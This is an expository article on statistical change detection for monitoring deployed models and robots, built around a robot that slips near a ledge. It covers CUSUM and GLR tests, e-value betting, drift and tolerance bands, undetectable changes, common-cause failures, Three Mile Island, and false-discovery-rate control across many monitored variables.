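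They also compared two signals from the same world model. The model's uncertainty classified 92.0% of runs correctly and its prediction error 87.9%, though with only 16 test runs this is weak evidence. They attribute the difference to unfamiliar situations that can produce a small error by luck.

Other recent work calibrates less strictly. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a quantile of the calibration scores without the N + 1 correction, so it describes its error level as approximate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) likewise uses the empirical 90% quantile of the peaks. With 20 runs, taking the 18th smallest peak instead of the 19th raises the false-alarm rate from 9.5% to 14.3%. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) calibrates on 20 runs per task. On nine simulated tasks where the robot succeeds 30% to 70% of the time, it classified 79% of runs correctly,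 and its alarms came on average 47% of the way through the maximum run length.

| Monitor | Alarm signal | False-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Kurečka and colleagues | fair bets on the next state | at most α over the whole lifetime, under any policy |
| Huang and colleagues, surgical robot | misfit between the observed images and the world model | at most α per successful run and camera, if runs are exchangeable |
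| Ward and colleagues | the world model's uncertainty or its prediction error | the same kind per run, but the researchers concede that the assumption fails in use |
| *Robot-WATCHDOG* | prediction error or geometric distance | approximate |
| Zollicoffer and colleagues | surprise at the new image | none |
| Domberg and Schildbach | prediction error | none |

The lifetime guarantee may be achievable for some learned models. Kurečka and colleagues suggest betting against the discrete parts of models such as Dreamer, which already assign probabilities to their next internal state. But a single learned distribution is almost never exactly right, so a good bettor would eventually win even if nothing had changed. Engineers would first have to define an uncertainty set around the network's predictions that contains its ordinary errors but excludes the changes that matter.

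## Can slow drift or a change of unknown form slip past the alarm?

The robot's CUSUM is designed to detect wind that raises the slip rate to 0.45. Misjudging the size of a change delays the alarm, but misjudging its direction can prevent it. Suppose the robot carries goods to the right all morning. When the wind starts, its slip rate falls to 0.05, and the CUSUM's increments average −0.265 per move. The statistic stays near zero and will practically never trigger an alarm, even though the same wind will endanger the robot on its way back. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) plots a run of this kind, in which the statistic falls after the change and the delay becomes very long.

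A bet gains on average only if its guess is closer to the truth than the model is, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Betting half the money on 0.45 and half on 0.05 would cover drift in either direction. The log of the bettor's money would then be at most log 2, or 0.69, lower than if all of it had been bet on the better guess, and about seven windy left moves would make up that difference.

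### Letting the data choose the alternative

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) replaces the guess with the slip rate that fits the observations best. For a stretch of 20 moves:

| Slips in 20 moves | Log likelihood ratio for 0.45 | Log GLR | Best-fitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.31 | 2.88 | 0.05 |
| 5 | −1.71 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 4.57 | 5.48 | 0.60 |

A GLR version of CUSUM takes the largest such value over all possible starting moves.

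Choosing the slip rate after seeing the outcome makes the bet unfair. After a single slip the best-fitting rate is 1, which gives a ratio of 4, and after a single clean move it is 0, which gives 1.33. If the model is right, the ratio after one move averages 2, whereas a fair bet would average 1. Over 100 moves the average is about 13. Operators therefore need a higher threshold, which they can find by simulation.

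The GLR also takes a lot of computation. According to the survey by Xie and colleagues, it generally has no one-line update like CUSUM's, so the monitor must refit the rate at every step for every possible start of the change. A window-limited GLR considers only starts within the last w moves, but the window must be at least as long as the detection delay.

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) describes a method that takes less computation. The monitor estimates the new rate from the last w observations, uses that estimate to compute the likelihood ratio of the next observation, and adds the log of the ratio to an ordinary CUSUM. Because the estimate never uses the observation it scores, each ratio averages 1 under the model, and a threshold of b still guarantees an average run length (ARL) of at least e^b. The designers should keep the estimate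 within a sensible range, such as 0.35 and above, because a window without slips would otherwise give an estimated slip rate of 0.

Estimation error reduces the log evidence gained per observation by about K/(2w), where K is the number of unknown parameters and w is the window length. For the robot, K is 1, and a window of 30 moves lowers the average gain from 0.094 to about 0.077. With a threshold of 9.2, which guarantees an ARL of 10,000, the worst-case delay is roughly 150 moves, including 30 to fill the window, compared with 98 if the windy rate were known. A much shorter window gives poor estimates, and a much longer one takes too long to fill. Xie, Moustakides and Xie also describe a version that runs several window lengths in parallel, so operators don't have to choose a single length.

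### The price of not knowing

The method of mixtures spreads the bettor's money over all the possible new slip rates before the data arrive. If the bettor spreads it evenly from 0 to 1, the mixture predicts slips the same way Bayesian run-length detection does within a run. The lifetime guarantee still holds, as it did when the bettor divided the money among start times.

After 100 moves with 45 slips, the mixture has about one eighth of the money of a bettor who knew the rate of 0.45 from the start. The mixture needs about 22 more windy moves to make up the difference. After n moves, its log wealth is at most log(n + 1) below that of the best-fitting rate, whatever the data. Saha and Ramdas use a bound of the same form, plus a constant, in their proofs about detection delay.

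*Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023) shows why a mixture ends up with less log wealth than a bettor who knows the true parameters. The loss is the negative logarithm of the share of money the mixture placed near those parameters, where "near" means within about 1/√n for each parameter after n observations. With d parameters, that share is proportional to n^(−d/2), so the loss grows as (d/2) log n. A bettor who learns a separate slip rate for each of 26 combinations of cell and direction has lost about 60 units of log wealth by the time the robot has tried each combination 100 times. The mixture of linear monitors in the previous section needs less data because the wind shows up in only a few features.

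When a single rate changes to an unknown value, not knowing when the change starts adds more to the evidence needed for an alarm than not knowing the new rate. Under a lifetime guarantee, an unknown start at move t₀ adds about ln t₀ + 2 ln ln t₀, according to *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*. For a wind that starts at move 10,000, the unknown start adds 13.7 and the unknown slip rate adds about 2.4.

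### How soon a slow drift shows

Now suppose that the wheels wear out, and the slip rate rises from 0.25 by 0.0001 per move. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove that when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is the time at which the accumulated KL divergence reaches the log of the ARL. Under a steady drift, the divergence per move grows with the square of the distance from 0.25, so the total grows with the cube of the time. For an ideal detector that knows the drift and compares each move with the fixed rate of 0.25, a threshold of 9.2 gives:

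| Drift per move | Moves until the alarm | Slip rate at the alarm | Chance of a fall at the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 230 | 0.48 | 11% |
| 0.0001 | 1,030 | 0.353 | 4.4% |
| 0.00001 | 4,740 | 0.297 | 2.6% |

Slowness alone doesn't keep a monitor with a fixed reference from detecting a drift. A drift ten times slower takes less than five times as long to detect, so the world has changed less by the time of the alarm than it would have under the faster drift.

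A detector can work without being given the drift's speed in advance. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) studies a GLR that fits an unknown slope, upward or downward, to normally distributed data. For one sensor with noise variance σ² and slope c, the expected delay is about (6bσ²/c²)^(1/3) when the threshold b is high. With the robot's numbers, this formula gives 1,010 and 4,700 moves for the two slower drifts, close to the values in the table. An ordinary CUSUM tuned to a rate of 0.45 does worse, because its increments average zero or less until the rate passes 0.345.

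A change that fades is harder to detect. Liang and colleagues show that detection works if the divergence shrinks more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of observations since the change, but their condition fails at 1/n. If the robot's divergence started at 0.094 and shrank as 1/n, its total would take about e⁹⁸ moves to reach 9.2.

Drift also makes it hard to tell when a change began. In an example in *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), a standard change-point method and Bayesian run-length detection each reported a single change, roughly in the middle of a gradual transition. An operator who trusted that estimate would treat roughly the first half of the transition as normal data.

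### When the baseline moves too

Some monitors compare new observations with recent ones instead of a fixed reference. Suppose the robot's monitor re-estimates the normal slip rate from the last 100 moves. Those moves are on average about 50 moves old, so under a drift of 0.0001 per move the baseline trails the true rate by about 0.005. Even at the oldest move in the window, the true rate differed from the current one by only 0.01. Both differences are much smaller than the baseline's standard error of about 0.043.

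Even without that noise, the monitor would gain less than 0.0001 of log evidence per move. Over the 2,000 moves in which the slip rate climbs from 0.25 to 0.45, it would accumulate about 0.12, far below the threshold of 9.2. The chance of a fall rises from 1.6% to 9.1% without an alarm.

The same monitor would usually miss a sudden wind as well. As windy moves fill the window, the baseline rises to match them, and the total evidence levels off at about 3. Conformal tests, including PITMonitor, have a milder version of this problem because their comparison group adds new observations but never drops old ones.

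Engineers sometimes remove a trend by monitoring only the differences between successive readings, which has a similar effect. Cao and colleagues show this with simulated aircraft-engine data in which one sensor's readings clearly rise as the engine wears out. The rise is almost invisible in the differences because differencing leaves only the small step from one reading to the next and doubles the noise variance. A CUSUM on the differences rose too slowly to be useful.

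The window-limited CUSUM described above also uses recent data, but only to estimate the *changed* world, and its reference stays at 0.25. With a window of 30 moves, its estimate trails this drift by less than 0.002, a lag too small to matter much.

Retraining can hide slow drift if the monitor adopts each new world model as its null hypothesis. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 moves a day, its slip rate rises by 0.00001 per move, and its world model is retrained every night on that day's data. Each day's slip rate is only 0.01 above the model's prediction, which gives about 0.27 of log evidence before the count restarts the next morning. After 20 days the slip rate is 0.45, yet every model has looked nearly right. A monitor that kept the original rate as its null hypothesis would have raised an alarm on the fifth day.

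Retraining the model is reasonable because it improves predictions. But the safety proof still assumes a rate of 0.25, so the monitor should keep testing 0.25 until someone redoes the proof with a new rate.

### Tolerating harmless drift

A fixed reference will eventually also raise an alarm about a slip rate that drifts to 0.27 and stops, where the chance of a fall is only 2%. The usual remedy is a tolerance band, which works like the robust model's uncertainty set. If the null hypothesis is "the slip rate is at most 0.35", for example, evidence builds up only at the rate of the KL divergence between the true rate and the closest tolerated rate. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves that this smallest divergence limits the speed of any detector, and constructs one that reaches the limit for the mean of bounded observations.

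The band delays the alarm. If the slip rate rises by 0.0001 per move, it leaves the band at move 1,000, and an ideal detector needs about 1,090 more moves to confirm this. By then the slip rate is 0.46 and the chance of a fall is 9.7%. Designers therefore have to set the edge of the band well below the slip rate at which the robot becomes unsafe.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, apply the tolerance to harm rather than to changes in the data. Their null hypothesis is that a model's risk (its expected loss, such as its error rate) exceeds its original risk by no more than a chosen tolerance. They compute an upper confidence bound on the original risk from held-out data and a lower confidence bound on the risk in use that is valid at every moment. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound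 by more than the tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities.

In one experiment, an image classifier trained on clean handwritten digits was given corrupted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of three corruptions (motion blur, a zigzag drawn across the image, and a shift in position), only the shift consistently harmed the classifier enough to raise the alarm, though it arguably bothers a human reader least. In another experiment, three levels of fog were added to photographs, and only the thickest consistently raised the alarm. A test for any change, harmful or not, could have flagged all six.

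When the data drift, their method tracks the running risk, the average over all observations so far, which dilutes a late change. If the robot makes 10,000 moves at a constant slip rate and the rate then rises by 0.0001 per move, its average slip rate doesn't pass 0.30 for another 3,700 moves, when its current rate is already 0.62. One way to avoid this is to build a change detector from such bounds, as in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), where the expected delay is shorter when the rise in risk is larger.

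Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss, given the past, is at most ε at every step. After a loss z between 0 and 1, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where λ is the stake, chosen from past data. If a slip counts as a loss of 1 and ε is 0.35, a stake of 0.44 gives multipliers of 1.29 and 0.85, the same as in the earlier bet against the robust model. The test doesn't need independent observations, and the shift may take any form.

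The experiments covered an outlier detector that faced a growing share of foreign images, a classifier of satellite photographs as land use changed over the years, and predictions for a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. The limit on false alarms was 10%. Comparing the running average loss with the loss limit produced too many false alarms. Among the monitors with a guarantee, the betting test had the shortest delays. Like the single bettor earlier, it takes longer to raise an alarm when the violation comes late. Using only a sliding window of recent observations shortens the delay, but raises the chance that a misleading stretch of data will cause a false alarm.

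### Waiting for evidence of harm

The main objection to these tests is that they require prompt feedback on whether each decision did harm. Some errors are visible at once, but a doctor may learn only months later that a diagnosis was wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the true labels to arrive late, but this also delays the alarm.

A test that monitors accidents has to wait for them to happen. Suppose the robot's operators counted falls at the ledge instead of slips. Wind raises the chance of a fall from 1.6% to 9.1% per visit, so a bettor who knew both figures would need about 34 visits, and about three falls, to reach 20 units. If the robot passes the ledge once every 1,000 moves, that would take 34,000 moves, compared with 32 moves for a bettor who watched the slips. Monitoring the model's predictions is therefore much faster than monitoring harm, but it also raises some alarms about changes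 that don't matter.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that needs fewer true labels. A second model guesses the labels of unlabelled cases, and a few true labels correct the bias in its guesses, so the false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the guesses are. Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor on an image classifier as the images became noisier, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images per step. The risk passed the limit at about step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm during the run. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods without labels also depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are difficult to check.

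## Which changes can no monitor see?

In Zhang and colleagues' last experiment, the monitor without true labels missed a harmful change. More fundamentally, some changes are hidden because they leave the distribution of the monitored data unchanged.

Suppose the edge of the robot's ledge crumbles, so that two slips in a row now cause a fall instead of three. The robot still slips on 25% of its moves, but the chance of a fall has risen from 1.6% to 6.3%. No monitor that receives only the moves and slips can detect this, and the proof is short. Let T be the time of the alarm. Whether T ≤ t depends only on the first t entries in the record, and perhaps on random numbers that the monitor draws itself. If the record has the same distribution with the change as without it, then for every t

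P(T ≤ t, with the change) = P(T ≤ t, without it).

Any monitor with a 5% lifetime limit on false alarms therefore raises an alarm in at most 5% of runs, whatever test it uses and however much data it collects after the edge breaks.

If the two distributions differ slightly, the chance of an alarm within n moves exceeds the false-alarm chance by at most √(n × KL / 2), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence per move. If the slip rate rises from 0.25 to 0.256, for example, the limit is 7 percentage points after 100 moves.

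The argument also covers monitors that receive a model's inputs but no information about whether its predictions were right. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) notes that if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of anything computed from them. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested such a monitor on models that predict from tables of data. The researchers changed the relation between inputs and labels but left the inputs alone. On nine of ten datasets, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, while the monitor's score for telling shifted from unshifted data stayed within 0.03 of chance on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor reacted on the tenth dataset only because the sampling method had slightly altered the inputs.

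### Discarding data

A monitor usually receives a summary of what the sensors record. Let X be the full record and Y the summary, computed in the same way before and after the change. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes, derives the data-processing inequality from a chain rule:

KL(X) = KL(Y) + KL(X given Y).

The last term is the average divergence in whatever the summary leaves out. It can't be negative, so KL(Y) is at most KL(X). By Lorden's formula, discarding data therefore can't reduce the shortest possible delay.

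When the wind starts, readings from the wind gauge in an earlier section rise by two standard deviations, a divergence of 2 per reading. If the engineers replace the readings with a warning light that comes on above one standard deviation, the divergence falls to 1.14, and the delay at a run length of 10,000 rises from about five readings to about eight. With a threshold of five standard deviations, the light stays off for an average of 740 readings after the wind starts.

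*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) uses the same split to separate the detectable part of a change from the hidden part. It shows that a stream of handwritten digits can turn into letters without setting off a test that uses only a classifier's confidence. Monitors that only score the model's forecasts can have such a blind spot too, and monitors also miss changes in regions that the robot never visits. *Change Detection with Compressive Measurements* (Atia, 2014) calculates how much longer Shiryaev's test takes to detect a change when the monitor receives fewer numbers than the sensors produce. If the noise is independent and equally strong across sensors, replacing 100 readings with 25 random mixtures of them keeps a quarter of the divergence on average, so detection takes about four times as long.

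### Two brakes that fail together

Suppose the robot has two emergency brakes, and each fails in 1% of emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of emergencies. Now suppose the brakes start to always fail together, perhaps because a technician connected both to the same battery. Each brake's failure rate is still 1%, so monitoring each one separately would not detect the change. But both brakes now fail in 1% of emergencies, a hundred times more often than before.

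| Outcome of a demand | Independent failures | Coinciding failures | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 98.01% | 99% | 1.01 |
| Only the first fails | 0.99% | 0% | 0 |
| Only the second fails | 0.99% | 0% | 0 |
| Both fail | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The KL divergence is zero for each brake alone and 0.056 per demand for the pair. A CUSUM on the joint outcomes with an average run length (ARL) of at least 10,000 demands usually raises its alarm at the second double failure, after about 190 demands. On real demands, waiting for a second double failure would be too dangerous. Operators can collect the evidence safely by triggering both brakes together in drills. Testing the brakes on different days measures only their separate failure rates.

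Dependence need not be complete to do damage. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, approximates the probability that two barriers both fail as

q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂,

where q_cc is the probability that a shared cause defeats both, and q₁ and q₂ are the remaining, independent failure probabilities. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each brake's failures, q_cc is 0.1% and the joint failure rate is 0.108%, nearly eleven times the independent figure.

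If only the separate rates are known, the rate at which both brakes fail could be anywhere from 0 to 1%, so a cautious safety argument must assume the second brake adds no protection. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves bounds of this kind from each component's reliability alone. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) notes the same problem when a person and an AI system check the same work. A person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 70% will together miss 6% if their errors are independent, but up to 20% if they overlook the same hazards.

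### Accidents too rare to count

Some changes affect the monitored data so rarely that the evidence comes too late. Suppose the probability of an accident rises from one in a million per step to one in ten thousand. The KL divergence is only 0.00036 per step, so Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 25,000 steps at an ARL of 10,000. The system would have two or three accidents in that time.

At this run length, the formula is not a true lower bound on the delay, because raising an alarm every 10,000 steps regardless of the data would give the same ARL and a shorter delay. A more sensible rule is to raise the alarm at the first accident, which gives an ARL of a million steps and an average delay of 10,000 steps. But the record can't provide evidence of the higher risk before that accident, because each step without one is slightly more probable under the old risk. A run of 10,000 such steps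 is 2.7 times as probable under the old risk as under the new one.

If the operators want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over two million steps, they can't raise an alarm after a single accident, because they expect about two even if nothing changes. They could raise one when two accidents happen within 25,000 steps. This rule stays within the limit and detects the change after about 21,000 steps on average, by which time slightly more than two accidents have happened on average.

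Road deaths show the scale of the problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives RAND's figure as 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the rate on American roads in 2022 was about 1.34. By the same calculation, showing that autonomous cars do no worse than that would take 224 million miles without a death.

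These distances are now within reach. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest source of autonomous miles in the US, announced 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. But a monitor has to detect changes, and a fleet's software may change many times over such distances. If an update doubled a death rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles, a bettor who knew both rates would need about 580 million miles and 15 deaths to reach 20 units. At Waymo's pace, that would take more than three years.

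Counting accidents by the month adds further delay. *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019) notes that a count-based method must always wait for the interval to end, whereas a monitor can evaluate the time between events as soon as the next event happens.

Monitoring slips instead of falls is much faster, as the previous section showed, but slips indicate the risk of a fall only while the relationship between slips and falls stays the same. After the edge crumbles, the slip rate is unchanged but the risk of a fall is four times as high.

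### Faults that the outputs hide

Control engineers have studied a similar question for machines with known equations. A system is observable if its measured outputs, together with the known commands, determine its internal state. For linear systems, *Informativity of noisy data for structural properties of linear systems* (2020) uses the unobservable subspace, the set of internal states that never affect the outputs. The system is observable if this subspace contains only the zero state.

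Detecting a fault is a different problem, because outside disturbances can imitate it. Varga (2017), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, calls a fault detectable if some filter of the outputs and commands responds to it whatever the commands and disturbances are. Leaving noise aside, the condition is

rank [G_d G_f] > rank G_d,

where the matrices G_d and G_f describe how the disturbances and the fault affect the outputs. In words, the disturbances must not be able to produce the fault's effect by themselves.

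For example, wind and a weak wheel motor can both take the robot off course. If the robot measures only its position, G_d and G_f both equal 1. Both ranks are 1, so no filter can distinguish a weak motor from wind of unknown strength. A wheel-speed sensor adds a second output, which the motor affects and the wind does not. G_d becomes (1, 0) and G_f becomes (1, 1), so the rank rises from 1 to 2 and the fault is detectable.

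A wide uncertainty set can hide a fault in the same way. If the designers widen the robot's model to allow for wind with slip rates up to 0.45, a motor fault that raises the slip rate to 0.40 no longer violates the model.

A fault may also leave only a brief trace. Suppose someone knocks the robot's camera, so that every position reading is now 50 millimetres too far left. A monitor that compares each *change* in position with the distance the wheels travelled registers one error of 50 millimetres and nothing afterwards. Varga calls a fault "strongly" detectable only if its effect on the filter lasts as long as the fault does. The robot could make this fault strongly detectable by comparing its position with a fixed landmark. *Data-Driven Robust Receding Horizon Fault Estimation* (2015) shows that, in some systems, a fault that grows or shrinks at exactly the right rate can leave the outputs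 unchanged throughout.

Redundant sensors also help. Two cameras that disagree reveal a fault, and a third can show which one is wrong. But if ice shifts all three images equally, the cameras still agree. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that redundant parts may share software, calibration or power. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends sensors that work on different principles. For the robot, these could be a camera and a laser scanner. The paper adds that this can't eliminate common causes of failure entirely.

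### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed when the pressure rose, but then failed to close. The reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, so the light looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open.

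The operators trusted the light and disregarded other indications. The pressure was falling while the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, was high. Either reading alone could mislead, but comparing the two would probably have pointed to the leak. The operators concentrated on the level and, fearing that the system was filling with water, cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if they had left the cooling on. An engineer at another utility had analysed this combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year earlier, but nobody had notified the plants.

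Several instruments also went off-scale during the accident. An off-scale instrument gives the same reading for every value beyond its limit, so operators lose information when they most need it.

### Choosing what to monitor

The accident suggests choosing variables by asking what the safety argument assumes, and then measuring each assumption as directly as possible. The robot's certificate of 0.25³ rests on at least four:

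| Assumption | What to measure | Chance of a fall if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The robot slips on 25% of moves | slips | 9.1% if it slips on 45% |
| One slip doesn't make the next more likely | how often a slip follows a slip | 9.0% if this happens 60% of the time |
| A fall takes three slips in a row | the distance from the path to the edge | 6.3% if two are enough |
| The robot knows which cell it is in | its position relative to a fixed landmark | 25% if it is two cells closer to the edge than it calculates |

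Counting slips tests only the first assumption. The second can fail while the overall slip rate stays at 25%, just as each brake's failure rate stayed at 1%.

If the robot can't read every sensor at every step, it can favour the most informative ones, just as it favoured the most informative moves when probing for wind. *FAST* (2026) chooses sets of sensors this way, and its detection delay is asymptotically within a constant factor of the best possible. Adding variables can make detection harder, though. *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams* (2015) shows that this happens when a monitor condenses all its variables into one likelihood score and the size of the change stays fixed.

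The main objection to starting from the assumptions is that nobody monitors an unwritten assumption. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. According to Sakharov, the flow was substantially larger than in the worst credible incident in an earlier risk analysis. Better statistics would not have helped, because better calibration can't recover a hazard that the model doesn't represent (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*).

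A monitor can bet against the model's forecasts for every variable the sensors record, without a theory of what might go wrong. If the robot's model predicted camera images, such a monitor could detect the crumbled edge even though nobody had listed the ledge's shape as an assumption. This works only if the change affects something the sensors record.

Near misses can extend the list. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators had also interfered with the emergency cooling. A 1974 safety study had found that small leaks of this size were much more likely than the large ones regulators concentrated on. Somebody had identified this hazard, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it.

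Operators can also record more data than they test, so that they can later check assumptions they hadn't thought of. At Three Mile Island, much of the evidence about the accident came from a data recorder that the reactor's manufacturer had installed temporarily during start-up and never removed. The regulator didn't require plants to have one.

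## How can many variables be monitored without constant false alarms?

Each monitored variable brings its own false alarms. Suppose operators monitor 1,000 independent variables with a separate CUSUM for each, and each CUSUM has an average run length (ARL) of 10,000 steps. If nothing has changed, a false alarm comes about every ten steps. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, simulated 100 separate Shiryaev-Roberts monitors, each with a guaranteed ARL of 8,000 steps. In 97% of runs, at least one raised a false alarm within 400 steps.

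The simplest remedy is to divide the error budget among the monitors by raising each one's ARL to ten million steps. The whole collection then has an ARL of at least 10,000, even if the variables depend on each other, provided that each monitor's bets are fair given everything the operators can see. Each threshold rises by log 1,000 = 6.9, so detecting the wind takes about 74 more moves (172 instead of 98, by Lorden's formula). The delay grows slowly with the number of variables, and a million would add only 147 moves. Some changes are visible only when variables are examined together, so the operators could also monitor all 499,500 pairs, for an extra delay of about 140 moves.

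The variables don't need equal shares of the budget. Suppose ten of them matter most for safety, and the operators give half of the budget to those ten and half to the other 990. The extra delay falls from 74 moves to 32 for the ten and rises only to 81 for the rest.

### Has anything changed at all?

Sometimes operators only need to know that the model is wrong somewhere, for instance to decide whether to stop the robot. They can then combine the evidence from all the variables into one number by averaging their e-values. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, note that this is always valid. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so it stays at most 1 however the variables depend on each other.

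Multiplying e-values is valid only if each one has an expected value of at most 1 given the ones already multiplied. Independent e-values satisfy this condition. Two sensors that record the same slips produce duplicate e-values, which violate it. The product of their likelihood ratios is 1.8² = 3.24 after a slip and 0.733² = 0.54 after a clean move. In calm air this product averages 1.21 per move instead of 1, so the expected running product after 20 moves is 48.

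A fleet of 1,000 robots, each on its own floor and slipping independently of the others, illustrates what each method can detect. The wind has blown since the first move, and the operators raise an alarm when the combined e-value reaches 20.

| Robots in the wind | Averaging | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 105 moves | practically never |
| 1,000 | about 16 moves | 1 move |

If only one robot is in the wind, its e-value has to reach about 20,000 to raise the average to 20. The product of the e-values fails in this case because each calm robot lowers the product's logarithm by an average of 0.086 per move. The product tends to rise only if more than 48% of the robots are in the wind.

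### Changes in a few streams or in many

Statisticians call a change sparse if it affects few data streams and dense if it affects many. If the operators knew which robots the wind would reach, they could add up only those robots' log likelihood ratios. Otherwise, they would in principle need a CUSUM for every subset of robots, and 1,000 robots have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

Yajun Mei's SUM-CUSUM (2010) gives each stream its own CUSUM and adds them up. It allows streams to change at different times. Each CUSUM has a floor at zero, so calm streams can't drag the sum down, but they still add noise. In calm air each robot's CUSUM averages about 0.8, so the sum for the fleet stays near 800 and typically varies by about 30. If the wind reaches 500 robots, the sum rises by about 90 in the first move. If it reaches only one, the rise takes roughly 1,000 moves to stand out, compared with 172 for separate CUSUMs.

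Yao Xie and David Siegmund (2013) assumed that each stream changes with some probability p. If a stream's log likelihood ratio is ℓ, it contributes

log(1 − p + p·e^ℓ)

to the total. With p = 0.1, a stream with weak evidence of ℓ = 1 contributes only 0.16, while one with ℓ = 10 contributes 7.7. The rule therefore suppresses most of the noise from calm streams and keeps most of the evidence from changed ones.

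Halme and Koivunen compared six procedures on 100 streams of normal data, at an ARL of about 1,000. They kept the total evidence per step the same whether 1, 25, 50 or 100 streams changed. Xie and Siegmund's rule and two others that suppress weak evidence were fastest when a single stream changed. They lost this advantage as more streams changed, while a window-limited CUSUM that shrinks all its estimates of the new means towards zero became steadily more competitive. Operators who don't know how many streams will change could run one monitor suited to sparse changes and another suited to dense ones. If both are e-detectors, averaging them delays detection by at most about seven moves in the wind example, as splitting a bet between two slip rates does.

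### Which variables have changed?

To repair a model, engineers need to know which parts are wrong. One option is to limit the chance of even one false report, but with many variables this can miss many real changes. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a looser criterion, the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of reports that are false, counted as zero when there are none. Keeping the FDR at or below 5% means that, on average, at most one in twenty reported variables hasn't really changed.

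Wang and Ramdas adapted Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to e-values. Their version, e-BH, ranks the K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk). It then reports the top k variables. For five variables and an FDR limit of 5%, the threshold is 100/k:

| Rank k | Variable | E-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slips | 70 | 100 |
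| 2 | wheel speed | 52 | 50 |
| 3 | camera error | 36 | 33.3 |
| 4 | battery temperature | 9 | 25 |
| 5 | gripper force | 1.2 | 20 |

The largest rank that passes is 3, so e-BH reports the first three variables, including slips, whose e-value is below the threshold in its own row. Dividing the budget equally would require an e-value of 100 for each variable and would report nothing.

With three reports, each false one adds 1/3 to the false share. Every reported e-value is at least 33.3, so each false report adds at most 1/100 of its e-value. The false share is therefore at most 1/100 of the sum of the unchanged variables' e-values. There are at most five of these e-values and each averages at most 1, so the expected false share is at most 5/100.

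This argument holds however the variables depend on one another. By contrast, Benjamini and Hochberg's original procedure, which uses p-values, keeps its guarantee if the p-values are independent or positively dependent. Under other kinds of dependence, the limit on its FDR grows by a factor of about log K. For 1,000 variables the factor is 7.5, which raises a 5% limit to 37%.

This robustness makes e-BH conservative. Its FDR is often far below the limit, as *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes, so it misses changes it could have reported. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) improves e-BH without further assumptions. For every group of variables that might be the unchanged ones, the improved procedure, closed e-BH, requires the group's average e-value to be at least the share of the report that would then be false, divided by α. In the example,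 closed e-BH also reports the battery temperature. The tightest check assumes that only the battery and the gripper are unchanged. One report in four would then be false, which requires an average of 0.25/0.05 = 5, and the actual average is 5.1. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) improves the p-value procedure in a similar way.

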